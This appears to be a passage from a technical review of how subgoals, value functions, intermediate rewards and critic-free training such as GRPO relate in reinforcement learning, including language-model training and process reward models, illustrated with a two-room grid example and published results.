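Jurgenson and colleagues use the distance equality to find shortest routes by repeatedly splitting them. They work with costs instead of discounted rewards. Let Vₖ(s, g) be the cost of the cheapest route from s to g that takes at most 2ᵏ moves, or infinity if there is no such route. V₀ is then the cost of a single move, and each table gives the next:

Vₖ(s, g) = minₘ [Vₖ₋₁(s, m) + Vₖ₋₁(m, g)]

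The minimum is over all states m where the route could be split. The longest route the tables can represent doubles each round, from one move to two, then four, eight and sixteen. In the two rooms, the entry for the nine-move route from the start to the goal is therefore finite after four rounds, whereas the one-step Bellman equation needed nine sweeps to give the start a value. But a round takes more work than a sweep, because the computer must try every m for every pair of cells.

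The agent splits its route repeatedly until each part is a single move, and the states where it splits form a *sub-goal tree*. The first split must be exactly in the middle only if the route uses the full number of moves allowed. With the nine-move route, each part can have up to eight moves, so all 16 cells on best routes, including the doorway, are tied. V(s, g) identifies the states where the agent can split its route without adding moves, but the procedure makes one of them a subgoal.

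Jurgenson and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that had to move among obstacles and get within 0.15 of its goal. An ordinary goal-conditioned learner ended 0.58 away on average and hit obstacles in 2% of tests. When the same learner followed subgoals from a tree, it ended 0.29 away on average and hit obstacles in 6%. Another controller, which had not learned to avoid obstacles, followed the subgoals and ended 0.13 away on average, but it hit obstacles in 25%. The subgoals made distant targets easier to reach, but the robot still needed a controller that could get from one subgoal to the next without hitting obstacles.

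In another experiment, neural networks predicted subgoals for a robot arm with seven joints that had to reach round a wall. With seven subgoals, the arm succeeded in 97% of tests when the network repeatedly split the route and in 49% when it predicted the subgoals in order from the start. The networks learned directly from the cost of the resulting routes, without a value function. The theory and both experiments assume that each move has only one possible outcome.

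### Learning which options are worth using

The *successor representation* is another table with an entry for every pair of states. Each entry gives the expected number of visits to one state when an agent starts in another and follows a fixed policy, with later visits discounted. Each column is the agent's value function if it earns a reward of 1 for each visit to that column's state.

Kotamreddy and Machado build eigenoptions from the eigenvectors of this table, which give directions through the environment much like those from the graph Laplacian. Earlier work had mostly used eigenoptions for exploration. In their *value-aware* version, the agent also learns Q(s, o) for each option, so it can choose options based on the reward they have led to before.

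They tested it in grids of four and nine rooms, running each of several start and goal arrangements 100 times. When the agent had 6 or 24 ready-made eigenoptions and stored its values in a table, it learned faster in nearly all the arrangements than agents that used eigenoptions only to explore. It also usually beat agents with options leading to bottlenecks.

Part of this advantage could still have come from better exploration. To check, Kotamreddy and Machado let the agent use only basic moves while it learned the options' values in the background, then tested it with the options after each episode. Value initially spread faster through eigenoptions than through bottleneck options, but the agent sometimes stayed on a poor route longer.

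The results were less clear when the agent had to discover its eigenoptions while learning the task. In the nine rooms, learning option values slightly improved the median run but made a few runs much worse. In those runs, the agent kept switching between options and left the area around the goal before finding it. A mistaken value does more harm for an option than for a single action, because one wrong choice can commit the agent to many steps.

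Neural networks also reduced the benefit. When they estimated only the option values, the agent improved slightly in the nine rooms and not at all in the four. When they also learned the options' policies, the agent usually performed about the same as one that used eigenoptions only to explore. Small errors in the networks made it hard to tell where an option should stop, so Kotamreddy and Machado ended each one after ten steps. In all these experiments, the task's values helped the agent choose among its options but had no direct role in defining their subgoals.

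### Subgoals that cover many states

A single state can be too specific to make a good subgoal. In the version of the two rooms with a key, the agent has the key in 21 of the 42 states, and the subgoal "get the key" should include all of them. With ten such items, the agent has a particular item in 10,752 of the 21,504 states. An agent that treated every complete state as a separate subgoal would have to learn to fetch the same item again for each combination of the other items.

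Bagaria and colleagues call this approach *state-reaching*, and propose a method for choosing which features of a state a subgoal should include. Their agent sees only images and looks for sudden rises in novelty, which it estimates from how rarely it has seen similar states. It compares the most novel image with less novel ones from the same stretch of behaviour. In the simpler version of the method, it replaces one feature at a time with the corresponding feature from a less novel image. If the novelty drops substantially, that feature becomes part of the test for a new subgoal, and the rest of the image can vary freely.

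The agent uses values after it has created the subgoal. It learns one goal-conditioned value function for all its subgoals and treats V(s, g) as a discounted probability of success. It considers an option only if this value is above a threshold, so the initiation sets follow contours of the value function, as in skill chaining. Among the available options, it favours those that have earned more reward or lead to places worth exploring.

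Bagaria and colleagues tested the agent in a grid of rooms with a locked door, a taxi problem and Montezuma's Revenge. In the first two, the agent gets no reward until it completes the whole task. A table of task values that began at zero would stay at zero until then, so it would contain no subgoals. The novelty method can create subgoals before the first reward.

In five runs per method, their agent had the best final average score in all three environments. It beat two flat agents, one of which also sought novelty, and a version whose subgoals had to match the entire image. The whole-image version beat the novelty-seeking flat agent only in the grid of rooms, so adding subgoals alone did not always improve the score.

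In Montezuma's Revenge, the test for the median subgoal succeeded in about 71 states. One subgoal required only that the player be in a certain part of the screen, and the agent achieved it in several rooms with different enemies and scores. Other subgoals were less useful because they depended on things the agent couldn't control, such as the position of a moving enemy. Bagaria and colleagues suggest removing these subgoals by estimating which features the agent can influence.

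## Can an agent do without explicit subgoals, or without a value function?

A flat agent with correct values already takes a best route, so explicit subgoals cannot improve its behaviour. But learned values contain errors, and when the goal is far away, those errors can easily be larger than the difference in value between a good move and a bad one. A subgoal can then help by giving the agent comparisons it is more likely to get right.

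### Small differences and large errors

*HIQL* (Park, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) analyses this problem with an agent on a line of cells. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, and rewards are not discounted, so a cell's value is minus its distance from the goal. The agent's estimate of each value contains a random error that tends to grow with the distance. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 5% of the distance, and the agent is 49 cells from the goal.

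A flat agent compares the two neighbouring cells, which have true values of −48 and −50. The errors in its estimates of these values have standard deviations of 2.4 and 2.5, so the error in the difference has a standard deviation of about 3.5. Since the true difference is only 2, the agent picks the wrong direction 28% of the time.

Suppose the agent first chooses a subgoal seven cells away, in one direction or the other. The two candidates have values of −42 and −56, a difference of 14, and the error in that difference is still about 3.5. The agent chooses the wrong subgoal about once in 30,000 times. It then chooses a step towards the subgoal by comparing cells that are six and eight steps from it. These values again differ by only 2, but they are small and so are their errors, which combine to 0.5, so the chance of a mistake is again about one in 30,000.

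In general, if the goal is T steps away and the relative error is σ, the flat agent chooses wrongly with probability

Φ( −√2 / (σ√(T² + 1)) )

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. With a subgoal k steps away, the probability is at most

Φ( −√2 / (σ√((T/k)² + 1)) ) + Φ( −√2 / (σ√(k² + 1)) )

The first term is for choosing the subgoal, and the second is for choosing a step towards it. A distance of seven is best in this example because it makes the two choices equally hard. A closer subgoal would make the choice of subgoal less reliable, and a more distant one would make the choice of step less reliable.

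The flat agent is worse off than one would expect from the 28% figure, because its errors are the same each time it returns to a cell. If one cell on the route points the wrong way, the agent steps back and forth forever. The chance that all 49 cells on the route point the right way is less than 3%. For the agent with subgoals, the chance that any of these cells points the wrong way is at most 0.3%.

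These figures assume that errors at neighbouring cells are independent. A neural network probably makes similar errors at neighbouring cells, and similar errors largely cancel when the agent compares the cells' values, so a real flat agent should do better than this one. The example also has no doorway or other bottleneck, so the subgoal helps only because it is at a convenient distance.

### Two policies from one value function

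Park and colleagues' method, HIQL, applies this idea to *offline* reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed collection of recorded runs. HIQL first learns a goal-conditioned value function, V(s, g), and then uses it to train two policies. The upper policy proposes a subgoal. It learns to propose the states that the recorded runs reached k steps later, giving more weight to those that raised the value for the final goal. The lower policy chooses actions to reach the subgoal. It learns by imitating the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that raised the value for the subgoal.

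Park and colleagues compared HIQL with a flat agent that learned a goal-conditioned value function but had a single policy. In the AntMaze tasks, a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze. In the Kitchen and CALVIN tasks, a robot arm has to complete four jobs, such as opening a microwave. The usual version of HIQL describes each subgoal with a compact code learned as part of the value function, and another version uses the complete state. These are some of the average scores out of 100:

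| Task | Flat agent | HIQL, compact subgoals | HIQL, complete states |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, large | 50.7 | 88.2 | 87.3 |
| AntMaze, extra large | 21.6 | 52.9 | 52.6 |
| Kitchen, partial data | 39.2 | 65.0 | 46.3 |
| Kitchen, mixed data | 51.3 | 67.7 | 36.8 |
| CALVIN | 7.8 | 43.8 | 23.4 |

In the mazes, both versions of HIQL did much better than the flat agent. In the kitchen, the result depended on how HIQL described its subgoals. When the subgoals were complete states, HIQL did worse than the flat agent on one of the two datasets. The CALVIN scores varied so much between runs that their average is at best a rough estimate of performance.

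A separate test in mazes seen from above is closer to the calculation on the line. Park and colleagues measured how often each agent chose the correct move in mazes outside its training set. The flat agent was right 60.3% of the time overall and 47.5% when the goal was at least 50 steps away. HIQL was right 68.0% of the time overall and 59.9% for the distant goals. Its advantage was larger for distant goals, as expected from the theory, but it still made far more mistakes than the agent on the line.

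Another agent in this test had an upper policy that proposed only the next state. For distant goals in the new mazes, it was right 47.2% of the time, no better than the flat agent. A second layer is therefore not enough, and the subgoal must also be far enough ahead for its value to be clearly distinguishable.

HIQL gives the subgoal thesis some support. Its subgoals come from the same kind of value function that the flat agent has, so the flat agent's value function already contained the information needed to choose them. But the flat policy could not use that information reliably, and the designer had to decide how far ahead to look. An agent also may not need the extra layer permanently. *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (2025) explores turning a hierarchy into a single flat policy.

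### Rewards along the way

Subgoals can also make learning faster by bringing rewards closer to the agent. In *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021) count how many sweeps of the Bellman equation it takes before the values lead an agent from the start to the goal. With a reward only at the goal, the number of sweeps equals the distance from start to goal. If every route passes through the same subgoals in the same order, and each subgoal gives a reward only once, the number falls to the longest stretch between consecutive rewards, counting the stretch from the start to the first subgoal. In one example, it falls from eight to three.

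In the two rooms, a one-time reward at the doorway would reduce the number of sweeps needed from nine to five, since the doorway is four steps from the start and five from the goal. Some values would still be wrong after five sweeps, but they would lead the agent to the doorway and, once it had collected the reward, to the goal. The state has to record whether the agent has collected the reward, because otherwise the agent could go back for more.

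Zhai and colleagues also trained an agent to play a small version of Pac-Man, in which the player must eat all the food without meeting a ghost. Winning earned 10 and losing cost 10. They compared three rewards for eating a piece of food, and also tried paying the agent for every move it survived:

| Reward for food | Reward for surviving a move | Win rate after 1,000 episodes | Win rate after 2,500 episodes |
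|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 78.0% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0 | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5% | 12.9% |

Rewarding the agent for eating food helped a lot early on but hardly at all later, as one would expect if subgoals help an imperfect learner and add little once its values are good. The reward for surviving did lasting harm. The agent can collect that reward repeatedly by dodging the ghost, but it can eat each piece of food only once.

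One-time rewards can also lead an agent away from the shortest route when there is more than one route to the goal. Suppose a second opening joins (3,3) to (4,3), so the goal is only five steps from the start. The short route is worth 0.656. Going to the old doorway first takes nine steps in all and is worth 0.430 plus 0.729 times the reward there. If that reward is more than about 0.31, the agent does better by taking the longer route. Zhai and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which the agent finds some route sooner but may not find the shortest one.

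### Planning over a few subgoals

Lo, Roice and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models*, avoid this trade-off by using subgoals to estimate values and leaving the task's best policy unchanged. Their agent starts with a list of subgoals. For each one, it learns two things about the surrounding states: how much reward to expect on the way to the subgoal, and how much discounting the journey will involve. It uses these to work out the value of each subgoal from the values of nearby subgoals, ignoring everything in between. It then estimates an ordinary state's value from the subgoals it can reach:

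v(s) = max over nearby subgoals g of [ r(s, g) + Γ(s, g) v(g) ]

Here r(s, g) is the expected discounted reward on the way from s to g, and Γ(s, g) is the discount for getting there. This is again the Bellman equation with a stopping time. In the two rooms, with the doorway as the only subgoal, this equation gives the correct value of 0.430 for the start after the agent plans over just the doorway and the goal.

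The agent uses these estimates for potential-based shaping, so errors in them cannot change which policy is best. The estimates let it learn from much more of its experience. After one successful run through a grid of four rooms, the simplest flat learner had changed only its value for the last move, which earned the reward. With goal-space planning, the same learner changed its value for every move it had made, raising it if the move had brought it closer to the goal and lowering it otherwise.

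In that grid and in two tasks with a ball moving around obstacles, goal-space planning made learning much faster. In the ball tasks, agents with and without it eventually took about the same number of steps to reach the goal. In the grid, Lo and colleagues gave the agent subgoal models they had trained beforehand, so the comparison leaves out the training those models needed.

Bad subgoals could still lead the agent to a worse policy, despite the guarantee about shaping. In one experiment, the four-room grid had two routes to the goal, and the only well-placed subgoal was on the slightly longer one. The agent settled on the longer route because the shaping rewards drew it there early on, and it did not explore enough to learn that the shorter route was still the best policy. Very inaccurate subgoal models caused similar problems, but models with errors of up to 20% in some places were good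 enough.

Lo and colleagues also tried using the subgoal values as learning targets, in place of the agent's own estimates. This was slower or led to worse routes, because an agent that moves only from subgoal to subgoal cannot take a shortcut that bypasses them all. Subgoals were more useful for guiding the agent temporarily than as places it had to visit.

### Is it the subgoals or the exploration?

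While it is learning, an agent with subgoals also covers more ground than an agent that randomly changes individual actions, because it heads for one place for several steps. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested how much of the benefit of subgoals comes from this, using four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to get round a corridor or push blocks. Agents with two layers did well, while ordinary flat agents made almost no progress.

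In one test, a flat agent trained alongside a two-layer agent, taking 30% of its training data from the two-layer agent's experience and the rest from its own. The flat agent learned about as well as the two-layer agent in three of the four tasks and slightly less well in the fourth, as long as it added up rewards over a few steps before updating its values. So once a flat agent had seen useful experience, it could learn from it without subgoals.

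Nachum and colleagues then designed two ways for flat agents to find such experience themselves. In the first, five flat policies learned the same task, and the agent switched between them at random every few steps. In the second, the agent spent about a fifth of its time following a policy that had learned to reach randomly chosen places. Each method matched the two-layer agents in three of the four tasks. The first method uses no intermediate goals, and the second uses explicit goals that are chosen without regard to the task.

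This doesn't conflict with the results for HIQL, which learns from recorded runs and so cannot benefit from better exploration. Nachum and colleagues' agents gathered their own data, so they could correct bad values by acting on them and seeing what happened. Subgoals seem to help with at least two separate problems: finding the reward, and choosing between moves when the values are noisy. Nachum and colleagues caution that they tested only a few kinds of hierarchy and did not test whether subgoals help an agent transfer what it has learned to new tasks.

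Finding good subgoals also takes effort. Zhai and colleagues assume that someone has already supplied them, as do Lo and colleagues. Klissarov and colleagues warn in their 2025 survey that discovering a hierarchy can take more effort than solving the task with a flat agent. The effort is easier to justify if the agent will use the same subgoals in many tasks.

### Aiming at one distant goal

Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, trained agents that did better without any intermediate targets. In one task, a robot arm had to move a block from one bin to another. The agent received a single example of the finished state and always tried to reach it. It got no rewards or demonstrations. It first learned to move its hand, then to push the block, and later to pick it up, all before it had ever put the block in the right place.

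The three robot-arm tasks were too hard to solve by luck, since a random policy did not succeed once in 600,000 attempts. Liu and colleagues' agents first succeeded after an average of 3,197 attempts at putting a lid on a box, 9,329 at moving the block and 15,895 at inserting a peg. They also had higher success rates than agents that practised on a series of easier goals chosen by people. An earlier method that generates its own halfway subgoals worked only on the simplest task, a spiral maze.

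So an agent can learn a sequence of skills without anyone giving it a sequence of subgoals, but this agent did learn about more than one goal. Its critic is a goal-conditioned value function that estimates how likely each action is to lead to any given future state, and its policy trains on many goals even though it only ever acts towards one. When Liu and colleagues trained the policy on the final goal alone, it did worse. The method also worked when the critic compared a vector for the present state and action with a vector for the goal, but failed when a single network processed the state, action and goal together.

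Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, explain how such an agent explores. The policy in effect gets a reward for visiting states whose vectors resemble the goal's. At first, nearly all the vectors are alike, so every state resembles the goal. As the agent explores, the critic learns to predict which states tend to follow which. Anything the vectors all have in common doesn't help with this prediction, and because the vectors have a fixed length, training replaces the common part with more informative differences. The explored states therefore lose their resemblance to the goal, and the agent goes elsewhere. After the agent finds the goal, the states along the successful route come to resemble the goal more, and the agent repeats the route.

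Bastankhah and colleagues prove that explored states lose their resemblance to the goal, under simplifying assumptions such as a goal vector that never changes. In experiments, they also observed this resemblance rising along the successful route, but they could not guarantee this in theory. The proof applies to a modified version of Liu and colleagues' method, because the original critic did not fix the length of its vectors. Bastankhah and colleagues also built versions that use tables instead of neural networks, and conclude that the exploration does not depend on a network.

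If this explanation is right, it counts against reading the agent's early values as a map of subgoals. Before its first success, the agent goes to a state because it hasn't ruled that state out, and the state may be nowhere near a route to the goal. In the two rooms, the agent might go to the dead end at (3,3), find that the goal isn't there, and stop going there. Following its values would be a sensible way to search even though they were wrong about (3,3).

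### Learning without stored values

All these agents have a value function of some kind. *Policy-gradient* methods show that an agent can learn without one. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. The agent acts, adds up its rewards, and then changes the parameters to make its actions more or less likely:

θ ← θ + α(G − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

G is the return that followed action a in state s, and α is a small step size. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in the parameters that most increases the probability of that action. The update makes the action more likely if the return is above the *baseline* b, and less likely if it is below. Any baseline that doesn't depend on the action gives the same update on average, but a good one makes individual updates less noisy.

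Suppose an agent in the two rooms moves at random until it reaches the goal. With a baseline of zero, every move it made on the way becomes more likely, including those in the wrong direction. Over many runs, useful moves lead to higher returns than useless ones, and the agent gradually learns to walk through the doorway to the goal. It stores only the probability of each move in each cell, so it has no number for how good the doorway is.

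This agent takes the same route as an agent with a complete table of values, but the doorway is not even an implicit subgoal for it, because it does not use values to choose its moves. Someone who knew its policy and the layout of the rooms could still calculate V for the doorway. An agent can therefore pass through the right intermediate states without any stored map.

Learning this way is slow because the agent has to finish a run before learning from it, and it cannot tell which moves were responsible for the result. Many policy-gradient methods therefore add a critic that estimates V(s), giving each state its own baseline.

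### Training language models without a critic

A language model is a policy in the same sense. In *Q-SFT* (2024), the state is the text so far, and the action is the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) studies a simple case that resembles the two rooms. The model must write a path between two points in a network, one point at a time. In the paper's policy-gradient version, the reward comes only at the end and depends on whether the whole path is valid.

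A critic for a large language model has to estimate the value of every partial text, and is often a large network itself. Some methods do without a critic by having the model answer the same question several times and comparing the answers' rewards. The best known is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). Suppose the model gives eight answers, of which two are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.25. Training makes every token in the correct answers more likely, because their reward is 0.75 above the average, and every token in the wrong answers less likely, because their reward is 0.25 below it. GRPO also divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here 0.433, which gives 1.73 and −0.58.

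The average of 0.25 estimates the model's chance of answering correctly from the start, which is V for the state that contains only the question. The method has no estimates for later states, so if a correct answer contains a useful third step and a pointless fourth one, both get the same credit. A model trained this way may still learn to break problems into parts, and it may write down a plan with explicit subgoals. Those subgoals would not have come from a stored value function, because training did not use one for the intermediate steps.

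It is hard to say how common critic-free training is among the most capable models, because their developers often do not publish enough detail to show whether they use a critic.

### Reading a language model's outputs as values

A language model may have action values even if nobody trained it to have them. To choose the next token, the model computes a number, called a *logit*, for each candidate. It raises e to the power of each logit and scales the results to get probabilities that add up to 1. An agent that maximises its reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour chooses its actions by the same formula, with scaled Q-values in place of the logits. We can therefore treat any language model as such an agent and its logits as Q-values.

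*From r to Q* (2024) develops this reading, and describes a language model as "secretly a Q-function" in its subtitle. It proves that when an agent writes text one token at a time, and one policy is held fixed for reference, each reward function corresponds to exactly one optimal Q-function, and the reverse. To recover the reward for a token, we subtract the value of the resulting text from the token's Q-value:

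r(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s′)

Q-values are more informative than state values. Compensating the agent in the two rooms for every bad move left V* unchanged but made Q* equal for all four moves in each cell.

Still, the model's behaviour does not fully determine its Q-values. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens with logits of 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 88% and 12%. Adding 5 to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the Q-values become 7 and 5, and the value of the state rises by 5. Ordinary next-token training and policy-gradient training both depend only on the probabilities, so neither favours one pair of logits over the other.

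Under this reading, the choices therefore show how much better one token is than another at the same point in the text, but not whether the present text is worth more than the text three sentences ago. A map of subgoals needs the second kind of comparison. Adding a different number to the logits at each point would move rewards from one step to another, much as potential-based shaping does, without changing the ranking of complete answers to the same question.

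The reading also applies to every language model, even one with random weights, because Cao and colleagues' theorem implies that any model's probabilities are optimal for some reward. So the fact that we can describe a model as pursuing a reward is no evidence that it learned to pursue one.

Training can instead make the logits serve as values. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* also trains its path-writing model by Q-learning, with the logits as the Q-values. The model gets a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for each jump between points that aren't connected. Adding 5 to all the logits at one point would now make them worse estimates, so training fixes their level as well as their differences. *Q-SFT* points out that learning values is very different from predicting the next token and usually requires changes to the model, such as adding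 value outputs whose weights are trained from scratch.

### Scoring a solution step by step

Some developers do train a separate model to score partial solutions. They can get the training data by stopping after each step of a solution, having the language model finish it many times, and recording how often it gets the right answer. The score then estimates V(s) for the language model's policy, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and no discount. These scoring models are called *step-level reward models* or *process reward models*, but a score of this kind is a value, not a reward. If a developer gave the language model the full score as a reward at every step, the language model could get more total reward by adding steps, for the same reason that an agent in the two rooms would wait beside the goal.

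Other step-level models learn from people's judgements of whether each step is correct. A step's correctness is different from its value, since someone can rearrange an equation without any mistakes and be no closer to solving it.

Scores based on the chance of success pick out important steps better than V* does in the two rooms, where the value rises by 11% at every step of the route. Suppose a model solves a problem in two of eight attempts from the beginning, two of eight after the first step, and seven of eight after the second, so the second step seems to be the one that mattered. Without a discount, a policy's value stays the same on average from one step to the next, so a large rise means the step was much better than the model's usual choice.

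But the rise depends on the model as much as on the problem. A stronger model that nearly always finds the second step would start with a score close to 1, and the same step would barely raise it. Likewise, if an agent in the two rooms is certain to reach the goal, its undiscounted value is 1 on both sides of the doorway, even though every route goes through it. So a sharp rise shows where a particular policy was likely to fail, and a step that every solution needs may produce no rise.

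The scores are also noisy. If the true chance of success is one half, an estimate from eight attempts has a standard deviation of about 0.18, so a rise from three successes to four is little evidence of a real difference. Comparing neighbouring steps has the same problem as comparing neighbouring cells on the long line. Halving the error takes four times as many attempts.
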